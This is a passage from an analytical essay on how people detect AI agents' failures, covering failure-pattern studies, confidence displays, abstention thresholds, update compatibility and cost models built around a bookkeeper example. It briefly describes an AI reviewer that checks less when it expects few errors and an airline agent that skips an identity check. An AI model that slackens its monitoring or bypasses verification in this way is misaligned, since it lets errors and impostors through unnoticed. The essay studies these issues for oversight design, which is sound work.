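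Players earned less with two rules than with one. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features, since any of them might have been part of the rule. Even a simple rule took time to learn. One player's Marvin failed on all small circles. The player first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. The player later made a mistake on a red one again before treating all small circles alike. Most of this player's mistakes came in the first 45 rounds.

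Bansal and colleagues also made the rule a less reliable predictor of Marvin's failures. When Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects the rule covered, and on no others, players still learned to choose correctly over time. When it failed on 85% of the objects the rule covered and 15% of the rest, the share of players choosing correctly stayed close to half.

The payoffs may explain part of that last result. When the rule was inexact, accepting a recommendation outside it earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when the rule was exact. A player who had worked out the rule therefore gained little by following it, and still lost 16 cents on about one in seven of the recommendations accepted outside it. The results may also make learning look easier than it was. Each condition had 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude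 people who weren't trying. This could also have excluded people who tried but never found the rule.

AI agents probably resemble the version that players couldn't learn, because they fail repeatedly on some tasks and occasionally on many others. Few experiments have tested this directly, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

The game also gave players far more failures to learn from than most agents do. In a related experiment with the same game, Marvin was wrong on one object in five, so players saw about 15 errors in 75 rounds. The user of a 99% reliable agent would need about 1,500 tasks to see as many. People also may not expect an AI's failures to follow a pattern. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* expected an AI's performance to vary less between types of question than a person's. They adjusted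 their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets of questions, then slowly after that.

### Telling people the pattern

Developers who know an agent's pattern of failures can tell users about it before they discover it themselves. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users short descriptions of how an AI performs on specific types of cases, based on what its developers learn in testing.

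*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this approach from an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. People with some experience of the strategy game StarCraft 2 defended a base with two groups of marines and could let an AI control one group. The researchers had planted faults in the AI. One fault made it stop attacking and walk towards the enemy if an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. The faults made the AI play badly in about a third of the attacks.

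After working through explanations of the AI's actions in recorded games, participants understood the AI better and scored higher. They got better at choosing when to use it and often found ways to prevent its failures, such as luring enemies out of the bottom left quarter. Similarly, a bookkeeper who knew her agent misread handwriting could ask suppliers for printed invoices.

Participants played before and after the explanations, so practice may have contributed, although the team found no significant improvement without the explanations. An earlier version of the game was much less successful. Its AI needed strategies too sophisticated for the team to explain in about an hour to people without a background in AI.

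Participants sometimes resisted what they learned. After a few failures, some called the AI terrible and were reluctant to use it. Others understood an explanation but rejected it because they assumed an AI would fail only in ways a human would, the same assumption that made parents lose trust in the Dewey chatbot.

The researchers knew their StarCraft explanations were true because they had planted the faults. They could find no sensible explanation for the choices of an agent that had learned to play Amidar, an older video game. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations, and its score fell sharply when the researchers marked parts of the board as already visited.

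Language models have some failure patterns that people can learn. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures to judge whether a pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fit the pattern, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit the pattern divided by the number of right answers that fit it. A pattern needs to score high on both. For example, "complex problems" might cover most errors but would also include many correct answers.

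The researchers counted a pattern of failures only if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model was wrong at least one time in three. In 4,900 school mathematics problems, they found five such patterns for GPT-3.5, covering 38% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o they found only one, covering 11%, so a user who learned it perfectly would still have no warning of the other 89%. The researchers looked only for patterns that matched topics in the school curriculum, so they may have missed others. Still, developers have good reason to fix broad weaknesses first, so more capable models may have fewer patterns left to teach users.

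The team asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 questions, taught them about the model's strengths and weaknesses, and then asked them again about the same questions. Eighteen became better at predicting when the model would fail. The study had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from seeing the questions twice.

Participants' accuracy in anticipating failures rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. The drop apparently occurred because participants applied descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. The bookkeeper might similarly learn to check "unusual invoices" but disagree with the agent's developer about which ones are unusual.

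An earlier study found that teaching people these patterns did not make their final answers more accurate. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone can know a model is likely to be wrong but still be unable to answer the question. Warnings should therefore be more useful to the bookkeeper, who can process a credit note herself, than to someone using an agent for work they don't understand.

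### When an update changes the pattern

What users learn about an agent can become wrong when its developer updates it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), using a 150-round version of the assembly-line game. Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had failed on all blue squares, for instance, it might now fail only on small ones. For other players, the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin had got right.

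Compared with no update, players did better after the first kind of update and worse after the second, even though the second made Marvin more accurate.

As an extreme example, suppose Marvin gets 20 objects in 100 wrong, all of them blue squares. A player who knows this accepts its advice on the other 80 and earns $3.20. An update then fixes the blue squares but makes Marvin wrong on 15 of the other 80. If the player keeps following the old rule, they gain 4 cents on each of 65 objects and lose 16 cents on each of 15, for a total of 20 cents.

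Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained simple statistical models to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data improved every model, but compatibility ranged from only 40% to 76%. Penalizing new errors during training could raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of overall performance.

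This measure would need adjusting for agents whose results vary from run to run. If an agent fails at random on one task in ten, an identical copy would be only 90% compatible with it, because the two would fail on different tasks. A developer would have to run each task several times to tell whether an update had really introduced new failures.

### Warnings about risky situations

Users can also get a warning when conditions make failure more likely. In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour* (2004), Bagheri and Jamieson told participants how the automation's reliability depended on the context. These participants caught significantly more failures than people in earlier experiments without this information. This was true even when reliability was constant and high, the conditions in which people monitored worst in Bagheri and Jamieson's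 replication of the complacency study.

The improvement seems to have come from a better understanding of the automation, which let participants divide their attention more efficiently. When the failure rate is constant, people can't use it to judge when to watch more closely, but information about context can help them do so. However, the two groups took part in different experiments, so other differences between them may have contributed.

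People may ignore such a warning if most of the cases it covers turn out fine. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent gets 3% of foreign invoices wrong and 0.5% of domestic ones. By the earlier calculation, checking is worthwhile when more than 2.5% of payments are wrong, so a warning on every foreign invoice is worth heeding. But 97 of every 100 warnings will be about correct payments. People in the false-alarm experiments came to doubt alarms that were usually wrong, so she may stop checking even though the warning is accurate about the risk.

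A notice that an agent "can make mistakes" is even easier to ignore because it applies equally to every task, so it gives users no reason to check one invoice rather than another.

### Confidence in a particular case

A system can warn users more specifically if it reports its confidence in each case. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a simulator, using an aid for detecting and dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw continually updated information about its confidence.

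Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working. The display may therefore have helped them recover from mistakes as well as avoid them. The pilots could also see for themselves whether the aircraft was responding as it should.

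An agent's confidence helps users anticipate failures only if it is lower on the failures than on the successes. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. An agent that gets 90% of invoices right and reports 90% confidence on every one is calibrated, but a bookkeeper can't use that confidence to decide which invoices to check.

Even when a model has a useful signal of this kind, its users may not receive it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared the probability that a language model internally assigned to its answer with people's confidence in that answer. People saw the question and the model's explanation, but not the probability. The table shows how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

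| Model | Model's internal confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People did only a little better than chance. Longer explanations raised their confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A detailed summary of an agent's work could have the same effect, since it makes the work look careful even when it is wrong.

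In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their internal confidence. They then selected the judgements in which the wording happened to match that confidence. For these, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Because the analysis selected from existing judgements, it doesn't show how people would respond to a model that always matched its words to its confidence.

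Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to correct the models. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who changed a model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. The instructor pilots, by contrast, had the skill to act differently when the aid was in doubt.

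These models are old, and the questions were deliberately chosen to include many on which the models were uncertain. But agents' stated confidence still doesn't reliably separate their successes from their failures, as the Princeton results showed. When an agent is confident about a mistaken payment, displaying that confidence can make matters worse by leading the user to think the payment is safe.

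### Handing the task back

An agent can also act on its own confidence by declining a task or handing it back, which is often called abstention. The simplest rule is to stop when the estimated chance of failure exceeds a threshold. The right threshold depends on what would happen to the task if the agent stopped.

Suppose again that an uncaught wrong payment costs £100, and that a check takes £2 of the bookkeeper's time and catches 80% of errors. Suppose also that she can process an invoice by hand, without error, for £5. If *q* is the agent's chance of failure, the average costs per invoice are:

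- **Release the payment unchecked:** 100*q*
- **Have the bookkeeper check it:** 2 + 20*q*
- **Hand the invoice back:** 5

(These figures leave out the time she needs to correct the errors she finds.) Releasing the payment is cheapest when *q* is below 2.5%, checking it is cheapest between 2.5% and 15%, and handing it back is cheapest above 15%. If a wrong payment would cost £10,000, the thresholds fall to 0.025% and 0.15%. It would be hard to show that an agent's confidence was accurate enough for the larger payments, since a failure rate of 0.15% is only about one failure in 670 payments.

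An agent that hands back more tasks makes fewer errors but also completes less work. How worthwhile this is depends mainly on discrimination, which is how well the agent's confidence separates successes from failures. For example, suppose an agent would fail on 20 of 100 tasks, and its confidence follows bell curves of equal width for successes and failures. The agent hands back the tasks it is least confident about.

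| Discrimination | Errors left after handing back 20 tasks | Errors left after handing back 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 16 | 10 |
| 0.54 | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| 0.75 | 11.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.94 | 5.0 | 0.6 |

The most accurate agent in the Princeton table succeeds on 80% of tasks and has a discrimination score of 0.54. On these assumptions, if it handed back 20 of 100 tasks, about 15 of those would be tasks it would have completed correctly, and it would still get about 15 of the remaining 80 wrong. Choosing the 20 tasks at random would work almost as well. With the best discrimination score in the table, 0.75, handing tasks back would be considerably more useful, but more than half of the errors would still be in the tasks the agent kept.

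Those agents stated their confidence only after finishing, so an agent that followed this rule would have to do the work first and then withhold the result. It could withhold a draft payment but not one it had already sent.

Developers also have little commercial reason to make agents more willing to stop. An agent gets no credit for handing a task back to the user if a benchmark counts only completed tasks, and users may see an agent that stops with an error message as less reliable than one that guesses.

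### Cases without a warning

All of these methods can make users less careful about cases without a warning, as happened with the air traffic controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's study when their aid missed a conflict.

Checking less is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an agent gets four invoices in 100 wrong and flags ten as doubtful. If the flagged invoices include three of the four errors, only one of the other 90 is wrong. That rate of 1.1% is below the 2.5% threshold, so the bookkeeper can sensibly leave those 90 unchecked. If the flagged invoices include only one of the errors, three of the other 90 are wrong, or 3.3%. She should keep checking all 90, even though a flagged invoice is three times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one.

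The first agent's flags have a discrimination score of about 0.84, higher than any agent's in the Princeton table. The second agent's score is about 0.58, near the bottom of the range. Both agents flag the same number of invoices, so the bookkeeper can't tell from the flags alone which one she has. If she checks only flagged invoices, she will find fewer errors with the second agent and may conclude that it rarely fails. To find out which agent she has, she has to keep checking some unflagged invoices.

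## When predictable failures are better than rare ones

Developers who work on making an agent's failures predictable could instead use that effort to make them rarer. Rabanser and colleagues favour predictability even if it means more failures, a principle they take from safety engineering. In an appendix they are more cautious, writing only that a predictable system is "often preferable".

The industries from which Rabanser and colleagues take the principle want the worst failures to be both well understood and extremely rare. Aviation engineers, for example, classify hazards by severity and aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues point out that if two models are equally accurate, developers can more easily debug the one that always fails on the same identifiable tasks, and keep it away from work it can't do. That is a good reason to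 want predictability when it doesn't add failures, but it doesn't show how many extra failures predictability is worth.

### An illustrative comparison

Suppose again that a missed failure costs £100 and a check costs £2. Agent A fails at random on 1% of tasks. Checking a task would cost £2 and save at most £1 on average, so the user checks nothing and loses £1 per task.

Agent B fails on 4% of tasks, but 95% of its failures fall within a recognisable 8% of tasks. The user checks only those, which costs an average of 16p per task. Failures outside the pattern add 20p. If checks catch 95% of the failures inside the pattern, the ones they miss add 19p, for a total of 55p. This makes Agent B the better choice, although it fails four times as often as Agent A. If checks catch only 80%, the total rises to £1.12 and Agent A is slightly better.

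In general, the expected loss per task is

loss = *s* × *c* + *f* × *L* × (1 − *k* × *d*)

where *s* is the share of tasks the user checks, *c* the cost of a check, *f* the failure rate and *L* the loss from a missed failure. The share of failures inside the pattern is *k*, and *d* is the share of those that checks catch, so the user catches *k* × *d* of all failures.

With these numbers, Agent B is better only if the user catches more than 79% of its failures. The threshold is high mainly because Agent B fails more often. Even if checks took no time or effort, the user would have to catch more than 75% of the failures of an agent that fails four times as often, or more than half if it fails twice as often. The number of checks matters less. A user who catches 95% of Agent B's failures could check 30% of tasks instead of 8% and still do slightly better with Agent B.

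The formula leaves out the cost of correcting failures that checks catch. If it costs £5 for the bookkeeper to redo each of those invoices by hand, Agent B's loss rises from 55p to 73p. Agent B would lose its advantage if each correction cost more than about £12.

Real failure patterns seem to fall well short of this requirement. The patterns researchers found in GPT-3.5's mathematics covered 38% of its errors, and the one they found for GPT-4o covered 11%. If checking took no time or effort, someone who caught 38% of an agent's failures would be better off with it only if it failed less than 1.6 times as often as the alternative. At 11%, the limit is about 1.1 times. Detecting the failures is also difficult. People in the silent-defect experiment fixed only 39% of the defects, but they didn't know what to look for. A bookkeeper who knows that her agent pays credit notes by mistake only has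 to notice that a document is a credit note.

Predictability may matter more when two systems are almost equally accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. The second system presumably needed less review because its failures were easier to identify.

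### Low and high stakes

Agent B's advantage also depends on the stakes. The table assumes that checks catch 95% of failures for both agents, and that the user checks nothing, only the pattern, or everything, whichever is cheapest.

| Loss from a missed failure | Agent A, loss per task | Agent B, loss per task |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | £0.10 | £0.20 |
| £100 | £1.00 | £0.55 |
| £1,000 | £2.50 | £4.00 |
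| £10,000 | £7.00 | £22.00 |

Agent B is better only when a missed failure costs between about £26 and £540. Below that range, missed failures cost too little for its failure pattern to save much. Well above it, the user checks everything with either agent, so the pattern saves no checks, and Agent B produces four times as many failures that the user could miss.

Assuming equal detection probably favours Agent A, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. One in 100 of Agent A's tasks fails, compared with nearly half of the tasks in Agent B's pattern. At the miss rates from the picture-search experiments, 7% for common targets and 30% for rare ones, the losses in the £1,000 row would be nearly equal, at £5.00 for Agent A and £4.82 for Agent B.

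### When rarer failures leave more errors undetected

If people become less careful as an agent improves, more of its errors could get through even though it makes fewer. The share of tasks with an undetected failure is

undetected failures = failure rate × (1 − share of failures caught)

If an agent fails on 5% of tasks and people catch 80% of the failures, 1% of tasks have an undetected failure. If the failure rate falls to 2% but people catch only 33% of failures, that share rises to 1.34%.

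This happens only if the share of failures people miss grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. Here the failure rate falls by a factor of 2.5, so the share missed has to rise from 20% to more than 50%. But if the failure rate fell below 1%, fewer failures would go undetected than before, even if nobody checked anything.

In the picture-search experiments, people detected a smaller share of targets as targets became rarer, but the drop was much too small to increase total misses. As targets went from one picture in two to one in 100, the share of all pictures with a missed target fell from 3.5% to 0.3%.

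The 1993 flight simulation looks more like the example, since people with steady, highly reliable automation missed more failures than people whose automation alternated in reliability and failed more often. However, the failures differed in timing as well as number. The two groups with steady automation caught similar shares of their failures, so the group with the less reliable version missed far more, roughly 56 compared with 16.

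Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters is the best evidence that a better system can lead to worse final decisions. But it measured the accuracy of the recruiters' assessments and doesn't show that the same would happen if an agent's failure rate fell from 5% to 2%.

Undetected failures can also increase when a system improves, because people use it more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency whose error rate halves while AI-assisted development triples the number of applications. The agency then approves 50% more harmful applications, even though no one has become less careful. The paper also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, in which employers have to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as the AI becomes more accurate.

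Having another AI do the checking may not avoid the problem. In an experiment reported in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed AI-written financial briefs and could look up each figure, with each lookup taking a stated amount of time. When the true error rate was available to it, the model looked up more figures if the rate was higher. An AI reviewer may therefore also check less when its estimate of the error rate is low.

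### Less accurate models and better teams

The team behind the assembly-line game has examined whether developers should accept lower accuracy for the sake of the person using the system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, considered an AI that recommends a decision and states its confidence. The person either accepts the recommendation or solves the case alone. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *β* points, and solving the case costs *λ* points of effort. Someone who solves cases correctly with probability *a* should accept the recommendation when the AI's confidence is at least

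*a* − *λ* / (1 + *β*)

If the person is always right, loses half a point for solving a case and loses one point for a wrong decision, the threshold for accepting the AI's recommendation is 75%. Below it, the person ignores the recommendation, so the AI's accuracy on those cases makes no difference. A developer could therefore give up accuracy on them to produce more recommendations that the person can safely accept.

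Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the team's expected score and compared them with models trained in the standard way. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones: two on credit, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital. The expected score usually rose and accuracy usually fell. On hospital deaths, a linear model's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 87.7%, while the expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760.

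The expected score depends on how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, so a model can raise it by becoming more confident about answers it already had right. When the researchers scored the actual right and wrong decisions, the hospital score fell from 0.800 to 0.765. Actual scores fell on all four real datasets, with both types of model they tried. The only clear gains were on an artificial dataset they built to illustrate the idea.

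On one of the credit datasets, the model learned to be uncertain about every case, and its accuracy dropped from 73% to 48%. The team's expected score still rose slightly, because the person then did all the work and, by this measure, did better alone than with the most accurate model.

The gains in expected score also mostly shrank as the penalty for mistakes grew. For hospital deaths, the gain disappeared when a wrong decision lost five points instead of one.

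No people took part in these experiments. The calculations assume a rational user who trusts the AI's confidence, which would be a poor policy with agents that are nearly as confident when they fail as when they succeed. The paper makes a good case that accuracy is an incomplete goal, but its results on real data give little reason to sacrifice accuracy.

### The value of knowing where an AI is weak

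In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans models the value of knowing where an AI is likely to fail when it does well on some tasks and badly on others that look similar. He places tasks along a line. The AI knows the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between, so its expected error is largest in the middle of wide gaps.

The gaps users land in are wider, on average, than the gaps as a whole. Gans compares this to a bridge with a 2-metre span and an 8-metre span. The spans average 5 metres, but someone crossing covers 80% of the distance on the long one, so the average span they experience is 6.8 metres.

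In the model, using the AI on a task is worth

1 − (expected squared error / *q*)

where *q* is the user's tolerance for error, which is low when the stakes are high. Not using the AI is worth 0. The results depend on one ratio, *R*, which is *q* divided by the average expected squared error. An uninformed user has to use the AI for everything or nothing. An informed user knows the expected error on each task and uses the AI only where it is worth using. (Gans calls this user "calibrated", but what the user needs is discrimination.) Putting numbers into Gans's formulas gives these average values per task, where a perfect AI would be worth 1:

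| *R* | Uninformed user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When *R* is below 1, the uninformed user does best to avoid the AI. Raising *R* from 0.5 to 1 therefore doesn't help that user, but it nearly doubles the AI's value to the informed user. Above 1, knowing where the AI fails helps less as the AI becomes more accurate, and by *R* = 4 it helps very little. Information about failures, and checks that provide it, are most valuable when the AI is almost good enough to use without them.

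Agent B did badly at high stakes, whereas Gans's informed user can avoid every bad task at any stakes because this user's knowledge is free and exact. If Agent B's pattern covered every failure and checks never missed one, Agent B would beat Agent A at any loss above £16.

In an extension of the model, large errors do disproportionate harm. Users with high stakes may then prefer an AI with a higher average error if it makes fewer extreme errors, so the severity of failures can matter more than their frequency.

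Developers could provide some of this information. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a related working paper, Gans (2026) argues that they should report performance by type of task, so that each organisation can weight the results by the work it does. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) also argue for measuring how unevenly models perform across tasks. The bookkeeper could then look up how well an agent handles credit notes instead of finding out from a supplier's statement.

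### When rarity matters more

A predictable pattern of failures is useful only if someone acts on it. Without checks, Agent B loses £4 per task and Agent A loses £1. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, and that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when working alone. Many systems still have a person available to step in. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

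Software could also use the pattern to hand those tasks to a person. If Agent B handed over the recognisable 8% and the bookkeeper did them by hand for £5 each, the loss would be 60p per task, and she would not have to spot any errors. This may be the strongest practical case for predictable failures, but it works only if the software can recognise the pattern before the agent acts.

When harm is irreversible, a check has to come before the agent acts. Reviewing the finished work can't bring back a deleted database that has no backup. A predictable pattern of failure helps only if someone stops the agent in time, and any failure outside the pattern still does its full damage.

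Long jobs cost more to check. At 95% detection, Agent B loses its advantage once a check costs more than about £7.60, and reviewing an afternoon's work could easily cost more than that.

Updates are another problem. Suppose an update halves Agent B's failure rate to 2% but spreads the failures evenly over all tasks. If the user keeps checking the same 8% of tasks, the loss rises from 55p to about £2. Gans assumes that updates never make an AI worse at anything, so users who keep their old habits only miss out on improvements. But in the assembly-line game, an update that introduced new errors made players worse off even though it raised accuracy. Users of an agent with rare, random failures have no pattern to relearn.

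Other people can also exploit a known weakness. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skips the identity check because a caller volunteers a booking reference. The caller is the real customer, so no harm follows, but anyone who guessed a reference could use the same shortcut. Once attackers know a weakness, they can trigger it as often as they like, and the failure rate from earlier testing no longer applies. Publishing a list of an agent's weak points would therefore help attackers as well as users.

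### The missing experiment

Better training can make failures both rarer and easier to predict, so developers may not have to choose between the two. Recent models are more accurate and better calibrated than older ones, but their ability to distinguish their correct answers from their incorrect ones has improved unevenly. Developers also tend to fix broad, obvious weaknesses first. The remaining failures could therefore become less predictable as they become rarer, even if no one intends it.

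No experiment discussed here separately varies how often an agent fails and how easy its failures are to recognise, then counts the failures people miss. The diagram study by Anthis and colleagues came close. It varied both how often the tool failed and on which tasks, but it measured what people would pay to use the tool, and participants had no errors to catch.

A direct test would need at least four groups, covering each combination of failure frequency (rare or more common) and predictability (random or in a recognisable pattern). Participants would have other work to do and would lose money for each failure they missed. Researchers would record missed failures and time spent checking, and could change the pattern halfway through to imitate an update.

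Because failures are rare, the experiment would need many tasks. If the invented figures for Agents A and B at 95% detection were right, 1,000 tasks per agent would produce about ten undetected failures with Agent A and four with Agent B, a difference that could easily be chance. With 10,000 tasks per agent, there would be about 100 and 39. That would take 50 people in each group doing 200 tasks each, and about one in eight of the people with Agent A would still never see it fail.
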